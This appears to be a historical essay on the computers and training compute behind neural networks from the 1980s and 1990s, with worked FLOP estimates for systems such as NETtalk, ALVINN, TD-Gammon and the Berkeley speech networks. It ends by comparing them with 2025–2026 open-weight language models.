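| **Text** | | | |
| Brown Corpus | texts from 1961 | 1.0 million words | Parts of speech |
| Penn Treebank, first phase | 1992 | 4.9 million tokens | Parts of speech; trees for 2.9 million |
| Wall Street Journal text | articles from 1987–1989 | 47 million words | None |
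| Canadian Hansard, as used by IBM | debates of 1973–1986 | 85 million words | None; French translation |
| British National Corpus | 1994 | 100 million words | Parts of speech, by program |
| IBM's trigram training text | 1992 | 583 million words | None |
| **Tables of records** | | | |
| Adult | 1996 | 48,842 rows | Income above or below $50,000 |
| Covertype | 1998 | 581,012 rows | Type of forest |
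| KDD Cup | 1999 | About 4.9 million rows | Normal connection or kind of attack |

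## The computers that researchers had

Researchers usually trained networks on these datasets using ordinary computers. For MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), a panel interviewed researchers in late 1987 and early 1988 and sent questionnaires to software suppliers. It found that people ran networks most often on workstations and personal computers, probably because these machines were so common. Supercomputers and most parallel computers were faster, but they cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

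### From the VAX to the PC

In the early 1980s, many AI groups bought a VAX, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment, for about $100,000 and shared it among several users. The VAX 11/780 ran at about 140,000 FLOP/s when solving Dongarra's standard set of equations. Personal computers were far cheaper, but an IBM PC with an added floating-point chip ran the same program at 7,000 to 12,000 FLOP/s, depending on the compiler.

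Workstations gave each researcher a machine of their own. A typical Sun-3 of the mid-1980s cost $10,000 to $20,000, and the basic model had 4 megabytes of memory. Dongarra lists 79,000 FLOP/s for a Sun-3 with the usual floating-point chip, a little over half the speed of the VAX.

The Sun-4/260, which trained the digit network, cost $39,900 in 1987 with 8 megabytes of memory and a monochrome screen. At four bytes per pixel, the 7,291 postal digits would have filled nearly all of that memory. Tech Monitor gives a price of $85,500 for a version with 32 megabytes, a colour screen and a 560-megabyte disk. The Los Angeles Times' *Sun unveiled a new line of workstations* (1987) reported Sun's claim that the machine performed as well as Digital's large VAX 8800 at a tenth of the price. Dongarra's figure for the VAX 8800 is 0.99 million FLOP/s. If Sun's claim held for floating-point work, the Sun-4/260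 did about 1 million FLOP/s, within the 0.4 to 2.6 million estimated above from neighbouring models.

Workstations then became cheaper and faster very quickly. *San Francisco Product Introduction* gives a list price of $21,495 for the new SPARCstation 1 in April 1989, with 16 megabytes of memory, a colour screen and a 208-megabyte disk. By March 1993, Hewlett-Packard's 9000/735 workstation reached 41 million FLOP/s with standard code and 107 million with tuned code. Dongarra gives corresponding figures of 27 million and 110 million for the Cray-1S, an early supercomputer, so a researcher could by then have had a desktop machine roughly as fast as an older Cray. In 1997 a Silicon Graphics Indy workstation cost about $12,000, according to *Computer History*, a collection of prices from online newsgroups.

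### Moravec's 1 MIPS plateau

Before 1990, the computers that AI researchers used improved much less than computers in general. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

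In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec argues that the money available per machine fell as fast as the price of computing. AI groups used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, when American defence money was plentiful, and $1 million machines in the 1970s. They had to settle for $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in the decade. Each new type of machine ran at roughly the same speed for a tenth of the price, so the field gained many more computers but individual programs ran no faster.

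By 1990 even a cheap personal computer, at about $1,000, provided 1 MIPS, so there was no reason to buy anything slower. Moravec found that the power available to each program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, ends at 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Doubling every year from 1 MIPS in 1990 would give 16 MIPS in 1994, 256 in 1998 and 1,024 in 2000, so his description is about right, though the growth was less even than it suggests.

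Moravec compiled the series by choosing typical machines for each period and rating their speed. For the 1970s he chose the PDP-10, a Digital mainframe he had worked on himself, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. For the 1980s he chose the VAX and the Sun-3. For newer machines he converted scores from standard test suites into MIPS, counting one point on the SPEC95 suite, for example, as 40 MIPS. He thought the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

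Moravec's plateau approximates the computing power that was typical. Sun Microsystems rated its Sun-3 models at 1.5 to 4 MIPS, and the Sun-4/260 had 10 MIPS three years before the plateau ended, so the Bell Laboratories group had about ten times the power that Moravec gives for the period. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether the series described the median researcher's machine or the most powerful one that any AI researcher could use. He treated this as separate from the question of whether slow machines had held AI back. Moravec answered that only a few exceptional areas had supercomputer power.

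Computer chess was the most visible of these areas. A winning program was good advertising, so IBM, Control Data, Cray and other companies lent their fastest machines or paid for special hardware. Some of the Control Data and Cray machines played chess during testing, before they went to weapons laboratories. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chips made only for chess and examined 200 million positions per second. Moravec multiplied this rate by the roughly 16,000 instructions that an ordinary program needed per position, which placed Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, although it had only about 1,000 MIPS for any other task. The chess points on his chart therefore show how much power an ordinary computer would need to do the same work. He believed that oil exploration and intelligence gathering also had access to the largest machines,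 because the results were worth the cost.

### Connections per second

Neural network researchers measured computer speed in connections per second, which some called interconnects per second. One connection per second is one multiply-add per second. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also measured memory by the number of connections a machine could store. These units let it compare computers with animals. It estimated a fly's speed at a billion connections per second, about a hundred times that of the usual simulation tools.

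For a network that is only being run forward, one connection per second is therefore 2 FLOP/s. Training takes more arithmetic, and researchers did not all count it the same way. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, counted each connection once for the forward and backward calculations together. Each weight then takes the usual 6 FLOP, or 4 if it is attached directly to the inputs and passes no error signal down. For a network with W weights, W₁ of them attached to the inputs, the conversion is:

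FLOP per connection = 4 + 2 × (W − W₁) / W

The factor is always between 4 and 6. Witbrock and Zagha tested their program on NETtalk, a network that learns to turn English spelling into speech sounds. 12,240 of NETtalk's 13,826 weights are attached to the inputs, so its factor is 4.23. The table applies this factor to the training speeds they collected for other machines.

| Machine | Millions of connections per second, in training | Millions of FLOP/s |
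|---|---|---|
| Sun-3/75 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| VAX 780 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| Sun-3/160 with floating-point board | 0.034 | 0.14 |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Cray-2 | 7 | 30 |
| Connection Machine, 64K processors | 13 | 55 |
| Warp | 20 | 85 |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 40 | 170 |
| GF11, 356 processors | 901 | 3,800 |

The VAX figure is close to the 0.14 million FLOP/s that Dongarra measured by solving linear equations, which suggests that the conversion is sound. The digit network's three days of training average about 42,000 connections per second, only slightly more than the rate for the Sun-3/160 in the table. But the Sun-4 spent part of those three days measuring errors and estimating curvature, so it could train faster than this average.

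Lincoln Laboratory's own speeds are harder to convert. The panel gives 250,000 connections per second for a Sun-3, at least seven times the training speeds in the table, so it presumably counted only forward calculations. But its figure for the Connection Machine, 13 million, equals the training speed in the table. For the VAX, the panel gives 100,000 per second in one of its tables and 2 million in another. Dongarra's 32-bit measurement for the VAX 11/780 corresponds to about 125,000 multiply-adds per second, which supports the lower figure. The panel warned that probably only differences of an order of magnitude were significant.

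### Parallel machines and neural processors

The panel also collected prices and storage capacities, which show what a laboratory got for its money. The speeds below are rough, for the reasons just given.

| Machine | Price | Connections per second | Connections it could store |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | $5,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Texas Instruments Odyssey | $15,000 | 20 million | 256,000 |
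| Sun-3 | $20,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Warp, 10 processors | $300,000 | 10 million | 320,000 |
| Butterfly, 64 processors | $500,000 | 8 million | 60 million |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | $2 million | 13 million | 64 million |
| Cray X-MP, 1 processor | $4 million | 50 million | 2 million |

The Odyssey was an add-on for another computer, with chips designed for processing signals such as sound. These chips suited neural networks because signal processing and neural networks both consist mostly of multiplying numbers stored in a regular order and adding up the results. Add-ons like this offered by far the most speed per dollar, if software existed for them.

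The Connection Machine had up to 65,536 simple processors working at once. Its inventor, Danny Hillis, had neural networks in mind. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, a 2016 interview, he recalls that people tried them on it, but it was thousands of times too slow to make them really work. The customers wanted it for things like finding oil and designing aircraft.

The processors also spent much of their time passing numbers to one another. Moravec told Hanson that several AI laboratories had received CM-2s with 4,096 processors but used them very little. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation. The later CM-5 was more flexible, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars.

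Better programming could make training much faster, however. Witbrock and Zagha knew of a newer program for the CM-2 that trained networks at an estimated 400 to 650 million connections per second, at least ten times the speed in the table. Few researchers had the time or skill to write such programs, and Lincoln Laboratory's panel thought the difficulty of programming parallel machines seriously limited their use.

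Carnegie Mellon University's Warp had fewer but more powerful processors. Its programmers first gave each processor part of the network. They later found it faster to give each processor a copy of the whole network and a share of the examples, because the processors then had to communicate less often.

Witbrock and Zagha did the same on the GF11, an experimental IBM computer with 566 processors and a peak of 11.4 billion FLOP/s. Each processor worked through its own examples and added up the corrections to the weights. At the end of a pass, the processors combined their totals and updated their copies of the network. When they passed the totals around in a ring, the number of steps grew with the number of processors, and communication eventually took longer than the arithmetic. The speed fell from 222 million connections per second with 128 processors to 84 million with 512. Combining the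 totals in pairs, then pairs of pairs, took far fewer steps, and the speed rose to 1,231 million with 512 processors. That last run was only a test of speed, since some of the processors were faulty and the results were wrong. With the 356 processors that worked properly at the time, the machine trained at 901 million connections per second, just over half its peak.

Even so, the GF11 might not have finished learning sooner than a slower machine, because connections per second measure the arithmetic done, and the amount of arithmetic needed depends on the training method. To reach this record speed, the GF11 changed the weights only once per pass through 12,022 examples. A program that changes them after each example can learn NETtalk in about ten passes. On the GF11, ten passes would make only ten changes, which Witbrock and Zagha thought would hardly be enough. They estimated that updating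 after every 512 examples would cut the speed to about 180 million connections per second.

Other groups built hardware specifically for neural networks. The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley built the Ring Array Processor (RAP) by connecting signal-processing chips in a ring. It later built SPERT, an add-on board for workstations that used a processor of the institute's own design. Researchers there used both to train networks for speech recognition.

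Adaptive Solutions (1991) described a commercial chip, the CNAPS-1064, with 64 processors and enough memory for 256,000 8-bit weights or 128,000 16-bit weights. The company advertised 12.8 billion connections per second, or eight per processor in every clock cycle, so the figure must refer to 1-bit weights. At one 8-bit multiply-add per processor per cycle, the chip would reach 1.6 billion connections, or 3.2 billion operations, per second if every processor were busy. These are integer operations, so they are not directly comparable with the GF11's floating-point arithmetic.

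### Supercomputers

Supercomputers were easier to program than most parallel machines and ran many kinds of scientific work well, but most AI groups could not afford them. Computerworld (1988) reported a top price of $14 million for Cray's X-MP EA. Cray's rival ETA sold a small air-cooled model, the ETA-10P, for $850,000. With tuned code, it reached 146 million FLOP/s on Dongarra's larger set of equations.

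The table gives speeds for some of the fastest machines of the period. The first six figures are Dongarra's, for the same set of equations. The last comes from TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest computers published twice a year since 1993. TOP500 also ranks machines by how fast they solve linear equations, but under its rules larger machines can solve larger sets of equations.

| Machine | Processors | Peak, billions of FLOP/s | Measured, billions of FLOP/s |
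|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1S | 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Cray X-MP | 4 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Cray-2 | 4 | 1.95 | 1.41 |
| Cray Y-MP | 8 | 2.67 | 2.14 |
| Cray Y-MP C90 | 16 | 15.2 | 9.7 |
| NEC SX-3/44R | 4 | 25.6 | 15.1 |
| ASCI Red, June 1997 | 7,264 | 1,453 | 1,068 |

ASCI Red was the first computer to reach a trillion FLOP/s. Intel built it for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, using the same 200-megahertz Pentium Pro processors sold in personal computers. It stayed at the top of the TOP500 list until June 2000, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. Sandia's *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* reports that it cost $55 million and was built to simulate how nuclear weapons perform and how their parts age. The United States had stopped testing weapons underground and needed another way to check them.

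Moravec recalled that there were only a handful of earlier supercomputers, nearly all used to design nuclear weapons at the national laboratories or break codes at the National Security Agency. Even the weather service, he said, had to use cheaper machines. He thought AI researchers could not have afforded a supercomputer even by pooling several decades of the field's computer budgets.

Lincoln Laboratory's panel found that academic groups seemed able to get time on supercomputers and large parallel machines. Witbrock and Zagha list a speed for the Cray-2, so somebody must have trained a network on one. But the groups had to submit their programs and wait for results, and some complained that the software was harder to use than a workstation's.

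### The gap in 1989 and 1997

In 1989 the eight-processor Cray Y-MP, at 2.14 billion FLOP/s, was about 2,000 times as fast as a Sun-4/260 that did 1 million. The Sun's speed is uncertain, so the ratio could be anywhere from 800 to 5,000. The Cray was about 15,000 times as fast as a VAX 11/780 and about 27,000 times as fast as a basic Sun-3. These comparisons favour the Cray, because its programmers had tuned the code and the smaller machines ran a standard program. When the Cray ran the standard program too, it was about 300 times as fast as the Sun-4 and 2,000 times as fast as the VAX.

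The speed gap between computers in actual network training depended even more on the program. The Cray-2 trained NETtalk only about 260 times as fast as a VAX. It ran at 30 million FLOP/s, about 6 per cent of the peak speed of one of its processors. The GF11 was about 33,000 times as fast as the VAX. It was a single experimental machine, but it was one of the fastest computers in the world, and two neural network researchers were briefly able to use it.

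According to TOP500's *ASCI Red*, the machine had grown to 9,152 processors by November 1997 and reached 1.34 trillion FLOP/s, which is about 146 million FLOP/s per processor. A researcher with one Pentium Pro PC and well-tuned software could expect a similar speed, so ASCI Red, the fastest computer, was roughly 9,000 times as fast as the researcher's own. That gap was about four times as large as the gap between the fastest computer and a Sun-4 in 1989. For researchers who were still using a VAX or a Sun-3 in 1989, the gap had narrowed by 1997.

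The reason for the gap had also changed. In 1989 one processor of the Cray Y-MP was about 300 times as fast as a Sun-4, and no laboratory could buy anything like it for the price of a workstation. ASCI Red was fast because it had thousands of ordinary processors, which cost about $6,000 each including the network that joined them. A group with 30 PCs could in principle reduce the ratio to about 300 if the processors did not have to wait for one another. Moravec had already run learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks at a time over the holidays, but the rest of the year their users complained that he was slowing them down.

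## What was trained in the period, and how much computation it took

The best-known networks of the 1980s and 1990s trained for between half an hour and several months, usually on a single workstation or a special-purpose machine. Their papers usually give the network's size and the number of examples, so most of the totals below are calculated with the factor-of-six rule. These totals are up to a third too high for some of the networks, because most of their connections start at the inputs.

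### Reading aloud, steering and backgammon

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, the spelling-to-speech network that later served as a speed test for the GF11. Its input is a window of seven letters, and its output is the sound of the middle one. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter and a few for punctuation and word boundaries. The resulting 203 inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 outputs. The outputs describe a sound by features such as where in the mouth the speaker forms it. This makes 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections. The paper gives 18,629 parameters, which matches this count if every unit, including the inputs, also has a threshold.

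One training text was two pages of transcribed speech by a child in first grade, 1,024 words in all, and the network went through it 50 times. At five characters per word, counting the space, this comes to 5,120 examples:

6 × 18,320 × 5,120 × 50 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network of 10,000 weights on a VAX at about two letters per second, or 120,000 FLOP/s. At that speed the run would take 2.7 days, which agrees with their remark that such a network trained "in a few days". The trained network got 95 per cent of the sounds right in the training text and 78 per cent in the next 439 words from the same child.

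A network with 120 hidden units learned the 1,000 most common English words to 98 per cent accuracy, then got 77 per cent of the sounds right in a dictionary of 20,012 words. Five training passes through the dictionary raised this to 90 per cent. If the average entry has seven letters, those passes took about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 11 days at the VAX's speed.

ALVINN, a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University, took less arithmetic than NETtalk even though its inputs were pictures. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, gave it a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one unit that recorded whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, 45 of which stood for different steering directions. Collecting real pictures of roads in every kind of light would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a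 program to draw 1,200 artificial ones. The network went through them 40 times:

6 × (1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46) × 1,200 × 40 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Pomerleau trained the network on the Warp parallel computer and reports that it learned to follow roads fairly successfully in half an hour. The arithmetic should have taken under two minutes, since his group had trained networks on the Warp at 17 million connections per second. Drawing the roads and checking progress may have taken some of the remaining time. On new artificial roads, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90 per cent of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A conventional program drove the same course twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop and ran on the Warp, while ALVINN ran on an ordinary Sun computer in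 the van.

A program can also produce its own examples by playing a game. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, trained a network to play backgammon against itself, starting from random weights. For any position, the network estimates the chances of four outcomes: a normal or a double win for either side. After each roll of the dice, the program runs the position after every legal move through the network and plays the move with the best expected result. It then adjusts the weights to bring the earlier estimates closer to the new one:

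change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and ∇Yₖ measures how much each weight affected the estimate at step k. The sum runs over all the steps so far. The small constant α sets the size of the change, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁, so the result gradually comes to influence the estimates for earlier positions, all the way back to the opening.

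Most of the computation goes into choosing moves. Lecture slides from TU Chemnitz, a German university, give TD-Gammon 198 inputs and 40 to 80 hidden units. With 80 hidden units and four outputs, it has 16,160 connections. There are about 20 legal moves per roll, so choosing one takes 20 × 2 × 16,160 ≈ 650,000 FLOP. Learning from it takes about 320,000 more, at five FLOP per weight for each output that the weight affects: one for the gradient, two to update the running sum and two to change the weight. A game between good players lasts 50 to 60 steps, and MIT's *TD-Gammon*, a page of lecture notes, puts the training at 1.5 million games:

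970,000 × 55 × 1.5 million ≈ 8 × 10¹³ FLOP

This estimate could be several times too high if the program skipped inputs that were zero, as many would be in any position. Tech Monitor reported that an IBM RS/6000 workstation played about 300,000 training games a month. At that rate, 1.5 million games would take five months and require an average of about 6 million FLOP/s, which is plausible for a workstation of the early 1990s.

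Tesauro found that play improved substantially as he enlarged the network and gave it more games. A network with 40 hidden units and no built-in backgammon knowledge needed 200,000 games to match his earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features. Later versions added those features to the input. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. Version 2.0 also added a search that looked further ahead, so training does not account for all the improvement.

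### Predicting the result of a three-week run

Researchers at Bell Laboratories had more designs for digit-recognition networks than they could train on their full database. Training every design on a small part of the database and keeping the best might pick the wrong one, because a design that does well with 10,000 examples may improve little with more. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) proposed training each design on several small sets of different sizes and extrapolating its performance to the full database.

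Their method uses two error rates. The error on the training examples usually starts low, because a network can fit a few examples closely, and it rises as the examples become harder to fit all at once. The error on new examples starts high and falls. Cortes and colleagues assumed that both approach the same value a, and that the distance to it shrinks as a power of the number of training examples l:

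test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α

The sum of the two errors is then 2a at every size, and the difference is 2b / l^α. On a log-log plot, the sum is a flat line and the difference is a straight line with slope −α. The researchers fit both lines to the small runs, read off a, b and α, and use them to calculate the errors for the full database.

For example, suppose a network has a test error of 5 per cent and a training error of 1 per cent after 2,500 examples, and 4 and 2 per cent after 5,000. The two errors add up to 6 per cent both times, so a is 3 per cent. The difference between them halved when the data doubled, so α is 1. With 20,000 examples, the difference should be half a percentage point and the test error 3.25 per cent, and more data would not bring the test error below 3 per cent.

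The two curves need not be symmetrical. If the training error has a different constant, c, instead of b, the difference between the errors still gives a straight line, and a weighted sum of the errors replaces the plain sum.

Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on simple linear classifiers that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They trained the classifiers on up to 2,560 examples, with ten random training sets of each size, and very closely predicted the errors for training sets of up to 15,360 examples. The errors of a small network with a hidden layer followed the same straight-line pattern.

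The main test used a new version of LeNet, the group's convolutional digit network, with additional feature maps. Training on all 60,000 digits in the database would take three weeks. After runs on up to 12,000 digits, the new network was clearly going to beat the old one, but the group wanted to know by how much before starting the full run. From three data points, it predicted a test error less than half that of the old network. The group then trained on the full database, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

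A workstation of the time probably ran at 1 to 10 million FLOP/s, so a three-week run would have taken between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. With the same number of passes, a run on 12,000 digits would take a fifth as long, or about four days.

The value of α strongly affects whether collecting more data is worthwhile. If α is 1, doubling the data halves the gap between the error and a, but if α is ½, halving the gap takes four times the data. Theoretical work on simple networks put α between these two values, and the measured exponents fell in the same range. The exponents were also smaller for harder tasks, which the theory did not explain. Error on those tasks therefore fell more slowly, and its final value was higher.

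Müller, Finke and colleagues studied the same curves in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*. They trained small networks on a CM5, a large machine that succeeded the Connection Machine, to test what they already called "scaling laws". They observed the 1/l decay that theory predicted when they used many training patterns, and a faster decay with a medium number.

Like the Bell Laboratories method, modern scaling laws for language models fit a power law plus a constant to small training runs, and developers use them to decide whether a large run is worth doing. But Cortes and colleagues varied only the amount of data, so their constant a includes the shortcomings of one particular network. Modern formulas usually have a separate term that shrinks as the network grows. Cortes and colleagues also extrapolated by only a factor of five or six in data, whereas developers now extrapolate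 across several orders of magnitude of compute.

### Varying the network and the data together

Ellis and Morgan (1999), working at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of Broadcast News speech in *Size matters*. Morgan and Bourlard had earlier studied how the number of weights affects performance on new data in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, using both artificial data and real speech.

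The network in *Size matters* took nine successive frames of sound as input and had one hidden layer and 54 outputs, one for each category of speech sound. A separate program then searched for the sequence of words that best fitted the network's probabilities. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) reports that the experiment used hidden layers of four sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units) and four training sets (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours). The researchers trained a network for each of the 16 combinations and measured the share of words that the whole system got wrong on about half an hour of test speech.

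These error rates were between 32 and 44 per cent. They fell substantially over the whole range of sizes as the network and the training set grew together. Ellis and Morgan found that the best ratio for a fixed training time was about 25 training patterns, or frames, per parameter. They also found that doubling both the network and the training set brought diminishing returns for the largest systems.

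The ratio for each of the 16 networks follows from the design. Each frame has 13 numbers, so a hidden unit has 9 × 13 = 117 incoming connections and 54 outgoing ones. The frames are 16 milliseconds apart, or 225,000 per hour.

| Hidden units | 9.25 hours | 18.5 hours | 37 hours | 74 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 49 | 97 | 195 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 24 | 49 | 97 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 49 |
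| 4,000 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Moving one step up and one to the right in the table halves the network and doubles the data, so a pass takes the same amount of arithmetic, but the ratio changes by a factor of four. The experiment could therefore locate the best ratio only roughly, and the figure of 25 is not much more exact than "between 10 and 50".

The best-known modern counterpart is DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla language model, which found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best for a fixed amount of compute. The two studies' ratios are probably close by coincidence, because neighbouring frames of speech are nearly identical and the speech networks went through their data several times. The more important similarity is that both studies fixed the amount of compute and compared large networks trained on little data with small networks trained on a lot.

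If all the networks made the same number of passes, the 16 runs in the grid together took only about 3.5 times as much arithmetic as the largest one alone. The results led the group to train a network with 8,000 hidden units on all 142 hours of speech it had. This network used different sound features, with 28 numbers per frame, so it had (9 × 28 + 54) × 8,000 ≈ 2.45 million connections.

Ellis (1998) listed this network beside two smaller ones with the same features:

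| Hidden units | Speech | Training time | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% |

The last step shows no diminishing returns, but the largest network was also trained on more accurate labels, which the group had made by relabelling the speech with its earlier networks.

The compute of the 21-day run is uncertain because its developers described it in two ways. Robinson and colleagues give "some 10¹⁵ parameter updates", while *An overview of Speech Recognition research at ICSI* (Ellis, 1999) gives 10¹⁵ operations and a training time of 24 days. Ellis also gives 32 million training patterns, so one pass takes 6 × 2.45 million × 32 million ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If 10¹⁵ is the count of all operations, the network made about two passes. If it counts each weight once per pattern, the network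 made about 13 passes and used about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in total.

The network had 13 training patterns per parameter, about half the number Ellis and Morgan recommended, so it was too large for its data by their own rule. A network half the size trained on twice as much speech would have taken the same computation per pass and might have done better, but the group had already used the full training set. Transcribed speech was therefore scarce, as well as computing time, for the largest speech network in this series.

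Combining the large network with a recurrent network gave an error of 25.4 per cent on the development test, compared with 27.2 per cent for the best 4,000-unit network. According to Ellis, the group's complete system got 21 per cent of words wrong in the official 1998 evaluation, while the best system, from the French laboratory LIMSI, got 14 per cent wrong. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) nevertheless describes the successful speech networks of the 2010s as quite similar to the older ones, but with more computing power, more training data and better optimisation.

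### Six systems compared

| System | Parameters | Examples × passes | Training time | Training compute, FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, 1987 | 18,629 | About 5,000 letters × 50 | A few days, VAX | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 78% of sounds right in new text |
| ALVINN, 1989 | About 37,000 | 1,200 images × 40 | Half an hour, Warp | 1 × 10¹⁰ | Drove 400 metres at walking pace or slower |
| Digit network, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 images × 23 | 3 days, Sun-4 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 5.0% of test digits wrong |
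| Enlarged LeNet, 1993 | Not published | 60,000 images, passes not published | 3 weeks | 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹³ | Under half the old LeNet's error |
| TD-Gammon, 1995 | About 16,000 | About 80 million positions × 1 | About 5 months, RS/6000 | 8 × 10¹³ | Within a point of a former world champion over 40 games |
| Berkeley speech network, 1998 | About 2.5 million | 32 million frames × 2 to 13 | 21 to 24 days, special-purpose hardware | 1 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁵ | 31.6% of words wrong on its own |

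The speech network took at least 90,000 times as much computation as ALVINN, so comparisons with modern models depend heavily on the choice of early network. TD-Gammon had fewer parameters than NETtalk but took nearly 3,000 times as much computation, because it always had new positions to learn from.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 19 milestone models from before 2010, chosen for their influence or performance. The trend rises from 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010. A straight line between these values on a logarithmic scale gives about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for 1989, very close to the computation used for the digit network. The speech network is hundreds of times above the line for its year and well above the 2010 value. The trend therefore describes typical well-known models better than it does the largest training runs.

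### How researchers saved computation

Using small inputs was the most direct way to reduce computation. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose a seven-letter window partly because their computers limited them to small networks. With eleven letters, a network with 80 hidden units got 97.5 per cent of the sounds right after 55 passes, compared with 95 per cent for seven letters. The larger window halved the mistakes but needed about 50 per cent more arithmetic per letter. Pomerleau used only the blue part of the camera's colour image, which showed the road most clearly. The low resolution of his images also made real and artificial roads hard to tell apart, so it was easier to do without real training data.

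For images, connecting each unit to only a small patch saved far more arithmetic. The first hidden layer of the 1989 digit network has 768 units, each connected to 25 pixels. If each unit had been connected to all 256 pixels, the layer would have needed about ten times as many connections and ten times as much arithmetic. Sharing weights reduced the number of labelled examples needed, not the amount of arithmetic. In ALVINN, every hidden unit was connected to the whole image, and Pomerleau listed local connections among the things to try next.

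NETtalk's program also saved computation by sending an error signal back only when an output was off by more than 0.1, so the backward calculation took less work as the network improved. Another purpose of this threshold was to stop the network from overlearning what it already got right.

Researchers could repeat small experiments but seldom large ones. Cortes and colleagues averaged results over ten training sets for their linear classifiers and 20 for their small network, but their prediction for the enlarged LeNet was based on three points and one full-size run. From a single run, researchers cannot tell how much of a result is due to the random starting weights or the choice of examples. When Robinson and colleagues wanted quick results, they tested on 173 utterances instead of the full development set.

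Memory limited the size of some networks. The Berkeley system's recurrent networks ran on an array of 28 signal-processing chips with a combined peak of about 920 million FLOP/s, but the array's memory restricted the networks to 256 feedback units and about 80,000 parameters.

When researchers had a lot of data, they often chose a method that trained faster than a neural network. The Berkeley system used a neural network for sounds but a trigram model for words, trained on 150 million words of broadcast transcripts and other text. A neural network that chose among the system's 65,532 words would have needed one output per word. With only 100 hidden units, its output layer alone would have had 6.6 million connections, and one pass through the broadcast transcripts would have taken about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at least as much as the entire 21-day run.

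## Training data and compute in 2025 and 2026, and the size of the gap

Neural language models would have required too much computation for the Berkeley group. Today they choose each token from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand or more, and developers train them on tens of trillions of tokens. The best figures come from open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters and usually publish a technical report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep the token counts of their leading models secret.

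### Tens of trillions of tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training the larger of two models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. For open-weight models released in 2025, Meta reported about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout, Alibaba 36 trillion for Qwen3, Z.ai 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 and Moonshot AI 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. All the models in the table are mixtures of experts, so the compute column is based only on the parameters active for each token.

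| Model | Year | Tokens, trillions | Parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | 6 × active parameters × tokens, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 | 109 | 17 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3, largest version | 2025 | 36 | 235 | 22 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 23 | 355 | 32 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 | 284 | 13 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
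| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 1,600 | 49 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

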